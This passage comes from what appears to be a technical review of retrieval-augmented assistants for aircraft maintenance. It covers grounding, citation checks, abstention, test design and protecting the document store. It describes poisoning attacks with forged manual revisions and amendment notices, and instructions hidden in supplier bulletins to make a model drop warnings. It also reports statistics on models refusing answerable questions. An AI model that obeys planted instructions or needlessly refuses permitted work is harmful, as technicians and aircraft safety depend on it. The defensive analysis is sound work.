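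*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) studies a format in which the model writes the answer in its own words but must follow every claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet. A program can then confirm that the snippet appears in the document. The user can compare the claim with the snippet without opening another page, but still has to judge whether the snippet supports it.

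### Writing only from the retrieved passages

Immordino and colleagues instruct their drone-regulation assistant to answer only from the retrieved passages. It must not use outside knowledge, guess values or claim that an authority has approved anything. If the passages are insufficient, it must name what is missing. If the search returns nothing, it must output a fixed sentence declining to answer.

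Instructions like these make unsupported statements less likely but cannot prevent them, because what the model learned in training still influences each token. When retrieval was weak, the assistant tended to produce plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. The instruction to write as if the passages were part of the model's own knowledge may even have worked against the others, because it makes it harder for readers to tell where a statement came from.

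Rules in the program are stronger than rules in the prompt. For example, if the search finds no procedure text, the program can display a fixed message without calling the model.

What the model learned in training can also conflict with the retrieved text. If the model learned the pump's old torque from revision 14 and the search returns revision 15, the answer must follow revision 15. A developer can test this by changing values in a test copy of the manual and checking that the answers change with them.

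*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether small models abstain when a passage is misleading. The researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four that contained no answer. The models should have abstained, but prompting them to do so failed. Two of the five methods also asked the model the same question without any passages, for comparison.

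That comparison helps little in maintenance, because a disagreement may only mean that the manual has changed since the model was trained. A model that gives the manual precedence over its training cannot also use that training to overrule a wrong value in the manual, so document control has to catch such errors before the text enters the store. If two current passages disagree, the assistant should show both and refer the technician to engineering staff.

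### Reserving space for safety passages

A model that writes only from retrieved passages will omit any warning that the search did not retrieve. Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *RAGuard*, address this problem for offshore wind turbine maintenance by keeping safety rules in a separate index. For each question, the system takes a fixed number of passages from each index:

K = k(technical) + k(safety)

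Technical passages, however similar to the question, therefore cannot push the safety passages out of the prompt. An extension called SafetyClamp retrieves at least 25 candidates and fills the reserved places first. It then fills any spare places with the best remaining passages from either index.

The test used 100 maintenance questions, each linked to a technical answer and to the relevant excerpts from two sets of British regulations, on work equipment and on work at height. These are the results with embedding search:

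| System | Recall of technical passages | Recall of safety passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| RAGuard | 66.5% | 51.8% |
| RAGuard with SafetyClamp | 79.0% | 43.8% |

Ordinary retrieval missed almost all the safety text. Reserving space for it recovered about half, but retrieved considerably fewer technical passages. The paper also reports much higher safety recall from the step that selected the settings, 92% for RAGuard and 95% with SafetyClamp, and does not explain the difference. The lower figures match the paper's summary. With the chosen SafetyClamp settings, five technical and five safety passages filled all ten places, so the results do not show what the spare places add.

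Walker and colleagues also counted how often the system retrieved every safety excerpt a question required. RAGuard did so for 7% of questions and SafetyClamp for 6%. If a prompt includes one relevant warning but lacks two others, the model could easily write a safety section that looks complete. The study measured only retrieval, so it does not show whether the model would have used the warnings it received.

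Storing whole tasks, as described earlier, covers most warnings in an aircraft manual. Reserved places are more useful for general safety rules, such as those on working at height, that a task might not repeat.

### Citing and checking each sentence

Each sentence should have its own citation, with the document, revision and page, because a single citation at the end of a paragraph does not show which statements it supports.

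A citation can be correct even though the model did not use the cited passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can state a fact it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to match. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced citation decisions inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that these decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage refers to the same entity. This cue would favour any passage that names the hydraulic pump, including one for unmodified aircraft.

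A technician reading the cited page today only needs the page to support the answer. Whether the model took the answer from the page or from its parameters matters at the next revision, when the page has a new value and the parameters still hold the old one.

A second model or program can catch many unsupported sentences by comparing each sentence with the passage it cites. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds verification of supporting evidence into the writing of answers. It reports significantly better citations across five open models and four datasets, with no loss of correctness. None of this work was specific to aviation. Immordino and colleagues recommend adding a sentence check to their assistant to remove or flag unsupported sentences.

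Long answers need a very low error rate per sentence. If each sentence has a 99% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, the chance that a ten-sentence answer is fully supported is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For checking values, units and part numbers, an ordinary program that compares characters is more dependable than another language model.

Checking the sentences in an answer cannot reveal missing ones, so a second check should start from the source and confirm that every warning, condition and step in the task appears in the answer. If any step fails either check, the program should withhold the whole procedure and open the approved page, because deleting only the faulty step would leave an incomplete procedure that looks complete. Neither check can detect that a source passage has been superseded.

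### Results from the Swiss drone-regulation assistant

Immordino and colleagues tested their assistant at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, with support from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation. The assistant covers European rules for assessing the risk of drone operations. For each question, it retrieves up to ten passages and limits them to about 12,000 characters in total. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, writes the answer. The system saves the passages, prompt and citations so that a reviewer can reconstruct how it produced each answer.

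The first test used three types of question about each of a few passages from the rules. A direct question used the passage's own terms, a paraphrase used synonyms, and a reworked question also framed the issue differently. An answer counted as grounded only if the retrieved passages supported every sentence and the citations supported the claims.

| Type of question | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the first five | Grounded answers | Answers that used the right passage |
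|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Paraphrased | 75% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Reworked | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

For direct questions, the search always ranked the right passage first, and the model was instructed to use only the retrieved text. Even so, only half the answers were grounded in it.

The test was too small to show how often this happens. The paper describes five source passages and 15 questions. With five questions of each type, the score for each type would have to be a multiple of 20%, but the paper reports scores of 75%, which fit four questions of each type. The overall retrieval scores of 83.3% and 91.7% also fit 10 and 11 out of 12. The 50% figure for grounded direct answers therefore probably means two out of four, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The paper also lists 50% of answers to direct questions as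 grounded and none as unsupported or incomplete, which leaves the other half unclassified.

In the second test, the user described a planned flight by choosing from fixed categories for the drone's mass and altitude, the ground below, the airspace, and whether the pilot could see the drone. The assistant then produced four preliminary assessments, each with an explanation. The researchers ran every assessment ten times for five planned operations and compared the most frequent result with labels that people had assigned.

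| Assessment | Consistency across runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likely regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Expected depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 91.7% | 81.8% |

With five operations, accuracy can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. 66.6% would fit two operations out of three, but 80.3% requires a sample of at least 61. If consistency means the share of runs that agree, 50 runs cannot produce 83.3%, 86.7% or 96.7% either. Until the researchers explain these figures, the 81.8% average is not a sound basis for estimating how the assistant would perform in practice.

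The regulatory pathway scored lowest on both measures, although it may matter most because it indicates whether an operation needs a full risk assessment. The air-risk results show that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Running a model ten times and taking the most common answer removes random variation, but if the model misreads a rule every time, it will give the same wrong answer. Immordino and colleagues found that the four assessments could rest on different assumptions because the system generated them separately. They suggest checking the results against one another.

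### Deciding when to abstain

A system can control abstention by scoring each potential answer and showing it only if the score reaches a threshold. The score may come from the reranker or from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. A higher threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The developer sets the threshold using test questions, including some whose answers are not in the store.

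Neither similarity nor the model's stated confidence is a good score by itself. Similarity can be high for the wrong pump, and research that Immordino and colleagues cite finds that stated confidence often bears little relation to correctness, while token probabilities can be a better guide.

If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering costs less on average than abstaining when:

(1 − p) · cost of a wrong answer < cost of abstaining

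Suppose a technician spends six minutes searching manually when the assistant abstains, and ten hours on rework when it gives a wrong answer. The assistant should then answer only if the probability that it is correct is above 99%. Few systems can estimate that probability so precisely. If the error could reach an aircraft in flight, the harm can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and the assistant should open the approved page instead of writing the value.

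Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, measured abstention with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Because the game's updates are dated, they could ask about features introduced after the document store's cut-off date. They gave 27 models 700 questions that were answerable from the store and 300 that were not.

Without retrieval, the models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions, acknowledging that they lacked the information. Providing five retrieved passages raised this to 56.4%. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, it fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding query rewriting and reranking also reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. One likely reason is that a more thorough search gives a model more related text from which to construct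 an answer. Developers therefore need to retest abstention after improving the search.

Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that larger size alone does not ensure reliable abstention, and that training models specifically to abstain helps.

Some models denied that a new item existed. When asked about copper horse armour, which the game had added after the cut-off, one replied that it was not a recognised item and would give no protection. A maintenance assistant could similarly reject a valid new part number because nobody had loaded the latest parts catalogue. In that case, it should say only that the store contains no document about that part.

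A refusal should also help the user decide what to do next. In *PassiveQA* (2026), a program determines the reason for abstaining before the model writes the message. The user can tell from the message whether the topic is missing from the store or is present but lacks the necessary detail. A technician would report a missing pump instruction to the document controller. If the assistant lacks only the aircraft's modification status, the technician can supply it and ask again.

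A system that abstains too often is less useful. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer despite having enough information. The highest rates were 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training a model to abstain can make this worse. In the *Minecraft* test, Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the store could answer.

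Suppose technicians ask that model 100 questions, 95 of which the store can answer. At those rates, it would refuse to answer about 54 of those 95 and four or five of the other five, so more than nine in ten refusals would be unnecessary. Technicians would probably stop using it, and some might turn to a public chatbot with no access to the approved data.

An operator can reduce the time lost to refusals without lowering the threshold. When the assistant declines to write an answer, it can still list the nearest approved tasks and open the one the technician chooses, as Jo's tool does. If the right task is in the list, the technician loses seconds instead of minutes, which makes a strict threshold much easier to accept. The list needs to be clearly labeled as nearest matches only, because the store may not contain the right task.

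## Protecting the document store from attack

A system that answers only from its documents is instructed to trust the passages it retrieves. That instruction also applies to forged passages, so anyone who can add text to the store can change the answers. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model or the search program, as *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) notes in its formal description of the attack.

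Suppose the document store contains a forged revision 16 of the pump manual that raises the bolt torque for modified aircraft from 28 to 40 N·m. The filter for revision and applicability selects the forged passage because the forger has filled in those fields. The assistant answers "40 N·m" and cites the page. This answer passes any check that compares it with its source. The technician would see 28 N·m only by opening the manual in a certified viewer that doesn't use the same store.

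### How documents can carry an attack

The forged revision is a planted passage, a false statement someone adds to the store so the search will return it. The attacker may not need to know exactly what users will ask. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes planted rules that rank highly for every type of question the system's operators ask.

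An attack can also use accurate documents. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies documents that shift an answer through truthful but one-sided arguments. In aviation, this matters most for incident analysis, where a batch of selective reports could make a hazard look rarer than it is, and checking each fact would not reveal the problem.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a document, which is called prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from quoted text. A planted sentence in a supplier's bulletin could therefore cause the model to leave out a warning. Blue41, a security team at the Belgian university KU Leuven, points out that internal tools are exposed too, because they often process documents and emails from outside.

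Other attackers try to extract documents rather than change answers. An airline's store might hold a manufacturer's proprietary repair data, security procedures or reports that name crew members. A user who cannot open one of these files may still get its contents by asking the assistant for a summary. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) cites several studies of attacks that recover private text this way.

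### Signed manuals and free text

A digital signature lets an operator check where a file came from. The manufacturer computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs that hash with a secret key. The operator verifies the signature with the matching public key. Free-text sources rarely come with a check this strong.

| Source | Who can write it | What the operator can verify | Main weakness |
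|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signed manual | The manufacturer | Origin and exact content of the file | Someone reloads an old signed revision or changes the text after the check |
| Technician logs | Anyone with a maintenance account | Which account made the entry | A stolen account, or a false entry by its owner |
| Incident reports | Usually anyone who files one | Often little beyond when the report arrived | Invented or selective reports, hidden instructions |
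| Outside notices | Authorities, airports and suppliers | The channel that delivered the notice | A forged notice in a trusted channel |

A signature does not prove that the manual is correct or current. Revision 14 of the pump manual still has a valid signature, so an attacker could restore the old torque value of 31 N·m without forging anything. The signature also covers only the original file, not the passages a program extracts from it.

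Free text can mislead the system even when no one is attacking it. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tests both plausible false statements, which stand in for ordinary errors, and passages written to exploit the system. Honest mistakes in technician logs resemble the plausible false statements, and keeping logs in a separate index limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

Unusual wording is a poor sign of an attack in these sources. NOTAMs, the official notices that tell crews about temporary hazards and changes to facilities, are short and full of acronyms, and they don't follow normal English grammar (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2025). A filter for strange text would probably flag many genuine notices.

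### A test with forged building rules

The most relevant recent experiment is in Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026). The document store held official British building guidance, which, like a maintenance manual, attaches exact values to numbered paragraphs. The system, LightRAG, combined passage search with a knowledge graph that a language model had built from the documents.

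The attacker in this test could add a limited number of documents but could not change the model, the settings or any document already in the store. The attacker knew the exact test questions and wrote the documents to match them. These assumptions fit an insider or someone using a stolen supplier account better than an outsider with no access.

With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the false value and omitted the correct one in at least two of three runs. The correct value was missing from about 60% of answers, so the attack often prevented a correct answer without getting the model to give the false value.

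The search found the false text every time, even when only one false passage had been added. Adding more false passages made the attack succeed more often because false text then made up more of the evidence. The evidence still included the genuine passages, so better retrieval would not have solved the problem.

The thesis also tested three forged amendment notices. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. One notice changed the required stair width from 800 to 900 mm, and the answers gave 800 mm as the old requirement. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers correct because they still contained the true value. A forged temporary revision of an aircraft manual would exploit the same rule, that newer text takes precedence.

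The wording of the answers did not reveal the attack either. With planted documents in the store, accuracy across all questions fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers worded as firm requirements fell by only 4.3 points.

Attack success rates vary widely between studies. *TRIS* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on general-knowledge questions, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five passages per question. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) attributes such differences to the documents, the model, the search method and how the system splits text, so neither 22% nor 90% is a forecast for aviation.

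No one appears to have published a test of an attack on a store of aircraft manuals. The nearest aviation work is *α³-SecBench* (2026), which adds 20,000 attack scenarios to simulated missions in which language models control drones. Its attacks interfere with what the drone's system observes, and it does not test a document store.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Even a store with no planted text can change how a model behaves. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude. The questions covered 16 categories of risk, such as malware and disinformation.

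Each model answered first without retrieval and then with the five paragraphs that BM25 ranked most relevant among about 20 million from English Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

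Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | Without retrieval | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
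| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma's low figures overstate its safety, because they were partly a result of it being bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs.

An and colleagues examined a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it had added knowledge from its training despite being instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising sources, but they did not test this.

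Indira Saravanan and Fraser repeated the comparison with five open models and chose the documents themselves, which removed the effect of the search. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same topic without that information, the rate of unsafe answers was roughly normal or lower for three models, slightly higher than normal for one and clearly higher for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models behaved most safely with irrelevant documents, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect. The Bloomberg finding therefore holds for only some models.

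The Bloomberg study applies only partly to a closed aviation store. It uses "unsafe" to mean helping with something harmful, and it did not measure whether retrieval makes a torque value wrong. Technicians rarely make harmful requests, such as asking how to write malware, and approved manuals cover far fewer dangerous subjects than Wikipedia. The models tested also date from 2023 and 2024.

The study by An and colleagues does show that a supplier's safety results for a model without retrieval do not cover the finished system. In a side test more relevant to maintenance, they gave the models 445 harmless questions, each with five random, irrelevant paragraphs. A model that relied only on the documents should have answered almost none correctly. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% correctly, but Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% from what it had learned in training. Closing the document store does not stop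 a model from answering from its training, so developers still need to test the assistant with changed values in a copy of the manual.

### Checking documents before indexing

The first defence is to control what enters the store. When a new manual arrives, the document controller should verify its signature and compare its revision with the manufacturer's current list. A second person should approve the change. The indexing program should then accept only files whose hashes are on the approved list, and record a hash for every passage it creates.

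The thesis by He tested a related control. During the search, it ranked passages from documents not on an approved list so low that they never reached the model. The test used a different set of planted documents, which targeted the knowledge graph. With this control, accuracy on the 72 attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, and the attack's success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy on the other questions did not fall.

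Checking each sentence of the answer against its citation worked much worse. It reduced the attack's success rate to 4.6%, but mostly because it refused 72% of the attacked questions. Accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 90% to 15%. Reports of a low attack success rate should therefore include the refusal rate.

The filter could not check the knowledge graph's descriptions against the approved list because they did not record which document they came from. When the thesis left a genuine amendment off the list, the filter blocked its passages, but the system still answered 17 of the 20 questions that depended on it. With the amendment removed from the store, it answered only three. The amendment's text had reached the model through the graph, and text from a forged amendment could do the same. Documents therefore have to be checked before indexing, and every summary or graph entry needs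 a link to its source.

Adjusting the search is no substitute for protecting the document store itself. In a small test, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that combining keyword and embedding search cut retrieval of one kind of planted document from 38% to zero, but documents written to beat both searches still succeeded in 20–44% of attempts.

Controlled ingestion does not protect the operator from an attack on the manufacturer, a dishonest document controller who has a colleague's help, or honest errors in a signed manual.

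### Applying access rights before the search

The search should cover only passages that the user is allowed to read, so the filter for revision and applicability also needs to check the user's permissions.

If the system checks permissions only after the search, restricted text may already have reached a reranker or a stored copy of the results. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is even weaker protection, because a hidden instruction or a persistent user may get around it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews defences that include detailed permissions for retrieved knowledge.

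The same permissions must apply to summaries, page images, saved conversations and the list of nearest tasks that the assistant shows when it abstains, since a title alone can reveal a confidential investigation. Access rights cannot stop an authorised user from copying what they read. They also fail if someone mislabels a document, and they do not protect against false text in a document that everyone may read.

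### Treating retrieved text as data

A developer can mark the retrieved passages as quoted material and tell the model not to follow commands inside them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends separating and clearly identifying untrusted content. Some models are also trained to obey only the part of the input reserved for instructions.

Sources disagree on how well this works. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) claims that one such format stops the model from carrying out malicious instructions in the data. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that models still confuse instructions with data, and that defences which look strong against fixed tests fail when attackers adapt to them. The more cautious view is the better basis for design because real attackers can adapt too.

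In *SecureCAI* (2026), an assistant for security analysts still followed 3.2–5.1% of malicious instructions after training, depending on the type, compared with an average of 80.4% for the untrained model. Even at a 4% rate, an attacker who plants 50 independent instructions has an 87% chance that at least one works.

In the same study, filtering out suspicious text reduced accuracy by 15% on average because legitimate material resembled attacks. The problem could be worse in maintenance, where manuals consist largely of commands such as "Set the MASTER switch to OFF". Separating data from instructions does not protect against the forged torque of 40 N·m, because it is a false fact rather than a command.

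### Keeping the assistant apart from systems that can act

A hidden instruction does more damage if the assistant can send emails or edit files. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of an attacker tricking an assistant into forwarding private documents. A maintenance assistant should have read-only access to the store and no connection to email, parts orders, maintenance records or the controller's publishing tools. If an operator later adds one of these connections, a person should approve each action after seeing exactly what the system will do, as OWASP advises for high-risk operations.

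Restricting the model's output also helps. In Jo's search tool, where the model only ranks tasks, a hidden instruction could change their order but could not write a false step. Separation keeps the assistant from acting on a wrong answer, but a technician could still act on one.

### Logs and rollback

For every answer, the system should log the user, the question, the full prompt, the model version, and the hash and revision of each passage. If the controller later discovers the forged revision 16, they can search the log for every answer that used it and the aircraft concerned. Methods such as *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) are meant to trace a wrong answer to the exact characters that caused it, which could help when an attacker has planted a sentence in an otherwise genuine document.

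The controller can then restore a copy of the store from before the attack. Deleting only the forged file may leave its contents in summaries or graph entries, so the program should rebuild these as well. The controller must also reload any genuine revisions issued since that copy was made, or the restored store will contain superseded instructions.

Logs need their own protection, because they contain restricted passages and an attacker may try to erase them. Staff who work on the assistant should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Logs help only if someone notices the attack, and the confident wording of the false answers makes that less likely. After restoring the document store, the operator still has to find and inspect each aircraft affected by the false answers, such as one on which a technician over-tightened a bolt.

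## Building the test and measuring errors

To find an assistant's wrong answers before a technician acts on one, an operator needs a set of test questions whose correct answers qualified people have already found in the approved data. The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring, because almost any assistant looks reliable on easy questions.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the test set should be questions technicians asked during ordinary work. The tester should collect them before the developer tunes the system, and should keep the original wording, including abbreviations and typing errors. These questions usually include too few dangerous cases, so the tester has to add some. The examples below use the hydraulic pump and its invented torque values.

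| Type of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Real question | "torque hyd pump bolts", for an aircraft with the modification | 28 N·m, citing revision 15 |
| Paraphrase | "How tight do the bolts that hold the hydraulic pump go?" | The same value and source |
| Different aircraft | The same question for an aircraft without the modification | 25 N·m |
| Superseded document | A question about a value that changed in the latest revision | The new value, never the old 31 N·m |
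| No answer in the store | The torque for a pump whose manual nobody has loaded | An abstention that names the missing document |
| Warning or exception | "How do I remove the pump?" | The approved steps, including the warning to release hydraulic pressure |

For each question, an expert should record the aircraft, the date, every passage needed for a full answer and every condition the answer must include. A second expert should do the same without seeing the first expert's notes. If they disagree, the question or the manual may be ambiguous.

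In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering*, Silva, Marsh and colleagues describe AeroEngQA, a set of 80 questions about aircraft engineering that they made without help from language models. Four experienced engineers wrote the questions in their own words, discussed them as a group and took each one from a different document. Half the questions had no answer in the text supplied but still had to be related to it, which makes them harder for a model to decline than questions on an unrelated subject.

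The models in that study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, had difficulty declining to answer and often gave a wrong answer that resembled something in the text. Sometimes they gave a sensible answer to an "unanswerable" question, apparently drawn from their training. A tester of a maintenance assistant should mark such an answer as a failure even if it is true.

### Why questions written from the page are too easy

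Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, so many researchers have a model do it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, for example, used one prompt to have Claude generate each question together with its answer and page location. Such questions tend to reuse the page's wording, which makes the page easier to find with both keyword and embedding searches.

The prompt's list of chapter ranges to cover also omitted chapter 91, which contains the wiring diagrams. The expert review might not catch this, because someone who reads only the supplied questions may not notice that a whole subject is missing.

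Kim's questions come in pairs, one with the passage's technical terms and one without. The difference between a search's scores on the two versions shows how much it depends on matching words. An operator could create similar pairs by describing a fault to a technician who has not seen the page and asking them to write the question.

Kim's method has limits as a model for maintenance tests. It prohibits questions that ask for a single number, so it would never produce one about a torque value. GPT-5 had to criticise and revise its questions because many could not be answered from the passage alone. After revision, an automatic grader's average answerability score on a sample of 200 rose from 3.22 to 3.99 out of 5, so some questions may still be faulty.

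Ai and colleagues tried to prevent copying by hiding the raw maintenance records from the model that wrote the questions about general patterns. They gave the model a knowledge graph built from some of the records, along with statistics about the rest. This avoids borrowed wording, but the questions have no single target passage, so they cannot be used to test whether a search found the right one. People reviewed only a random subset of the questions.

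Model-written questions are useful for finding faults during development and for checking that an update has not broken anything. An operator should not use them to calculate the error rate it reports to its managers or a regulator. If a system finds the right passage for 95% of model-written questions and 80% of technicians' questions, the 80% figure is a better estimate of how well it will work for technicians.

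### Scoring each part separately

A single score for the final answer hides the cause of a failure and can also hide the failure itself. The tester should measure five things:

- Retrieval: whether every passage needed for the answer reached the model.
- Grounding: whether the retrieved passages support every statement.
- Correctness: whether the answer is right for this aircraft on this date.
- Omission: how many required warnings, conditions and steps are missing.
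- Abstention: how often the system declines when it should, and how often it declines when it should have answered.

Different responses to the pump question fail in different ways:

| Response | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "31 N·m", citing revision 14 | The cited page supports it | Retrieval and correctness |
| "28 N·m", citing revision 15, without the note that the threads must be lubricated | Retrieval, grounding and the value | Omission |
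| "28 N·m", from the model's training, when the search found nothing | The value | Retrieval and grounding |
| "The documents give no value", although revision 15 was in the prompt | Retrieval | Abstention |

Average recall can be misleading when an answer needs more than one passage. Suppose every question needs a procedure and a separate warning, and the search always finds the procedure but never the warning. Average recall is 50%, yet the search has never found everything needed for a safe answer. The tester should therefore also report the share of questions for which the search found all the required passages.

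Errors also differ in how serious their consequences could be. A maintenance engineer, not the developer, should define the severity grades before the test begins, so that nobody can play down an error after seeing the results.

| Grade | What the error could cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Lost time | The right task with the wrong page number |
| Moderate | Wrong work that a later check should catch | A part number for a part that doesn't fit |
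| Serious | Injury, or a fault that stays on the aircraft | A wrong torque, or no warning to release hydraulic pressure |

The operator should set a separate limit for each grade. An average score would be the same for a system with 20 wrong page numbers and one with 20 wrong torque values.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Separate measurements make it possible to calculate which improvement would help most. Let r be the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds, e the share of answers that are wrong after it succeeds, and a the share of retrieval misses after which the system abstains. If every answer given after a miss counts as wrong, then:

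share of wrong answers = r · e + (1 − r) · (1 − a)

Suppose retrieval succeeds 95% of the time, 3% of answers are wrong after a successful search, and the system abstains after 80% of misses. For 1,000 questions:

- The search succeeds for 950 questions, and 3% of those answers are wrong, which is 28.5.
- It misses for the other 50. The system abstains on 40 and gives 10 wrong answers.
- The total is 38.5 wrong answers, 40 abstentions and 921.5 correct answers.

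These figures are illustrative, though 95% retrieval success is close to the 93% recall in the Cessna study. The table also shows the result with 80%, because the system for Chinese airworthiness regulations found only about 80% of the relevant provisions. Each change halves one kind of failure and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrong per 1,000, starting from 95% retrieval | Wrong per 1,000, starting from 80% retrieval |
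|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 64 |
| Halve the retrieval misses | 34.25 | 47 |
| Halve the errors after a successful search, from 3% to 1.5% | 24.25 | 52 |
| Halve the failures to abstain, raising abstention from 80% to 90% | 33.5 | 44 |

With 95% retrieval success, most wrong answers come from questions where the model received the right passage. Even a perfect search would leave 30 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, because the model would still misuse the passage in 3% of cases. The developer should therefore work first on the model, the prompt and the checks on the answer, or stop the assistant from writing values at all.

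When retrieval succeeds 80% of the time, better abstention prevents the most wrong answers, but it only replaces them with refusals. Halving retrieval misses prevents almost as many and also produces 97 more correct answers per 1,000. A developer in that position should usually improve the search first, then test abstention again.

A real test also has to count needless refusals after a successful search and questions with no answer in the store, both of which the formula leaves out. Needless refusals reduce the number of useful answers without adding wrong ones. If 5% of all questions have no answer in the store and the system abstains on 80% of those, wrong answers in the first example rise from 38.5 to about 46.6 per 1,000.

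### What a clean test proves

If a system answers 400 test questions without an error, its true error rate may still be above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n

| Questions answered without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
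|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A 400-question test with no wrong answers is still useful, because a system that gives 38.5 wrong answers per 1,000 would have almost no chance of achieving that result. But a system that gives one wrong answer per 1,000 would achieve it about two times in three, and at 200 questions a day it would give a wrong answer every five days on average.

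One error in 400 questions raises the upper bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 after finding one error, the tester would need about 47,000 questions instead of the 30,000 needed with no errors. The bound is calculated separately for each grade of error, so a test with five minor errors and no serious ones in 400 questions still gives a bound of 0.75% for serious errors.

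Small tests support only weak claims. Silva and colleagues aimed for about 20 questions in each category, and they call their results only indicative. Even a perfect score on 20 questions would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%. Immordino and colleagues used an even smaller test for grounded answers about drone rules.

The bound also assumes that the questions are independent. If a test has 40 questions, each phrased ten ways, a missing passage would cause all ten versions of a question to fail together. In the worst case, the 400 versions count as only 40 independent questions, and a test with no errors gives a bound of 7.2%. Running the same question ten times has the same problem, because it measures how consistent the answers are but adds no new questions.

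The questions must also represent real use. If the test set has many deliberately difficult questions, the results must be weighted to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the system gets 2 of 200 ordinary questions wrong and 20 of 200 difficult ones. The raw error rate is 5.5%. If only 5% of questions in daily work are difficult, the expected rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. The operator should still report the 10% rate, because that is the risk for a technician who asks a difficult question.

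An overall error rate can hide poor performance on one aircraft type in the same way. If the 400 questions cover eight types equally, each type has only 50, and finding no errors in those 50 gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate for that type.

A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same questions will eventually get a clean result on them, even if the system still fails on others. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold back a separate set of questions and use it once, on the version the operator intends to introduce. If the model, prompt or search method later changes, the tester needs fresh questions.

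Showing that an error rate is very low takes a long time by testing alone. If an expert takes five minutes to grade an answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours. Restricting the output can reduce the work. If an assistant only opens approved pages, testers can concentrate on whether it opens the right one. Automated grading also reduces the work, but it adds errors of its own.

### How far to trust automated graders

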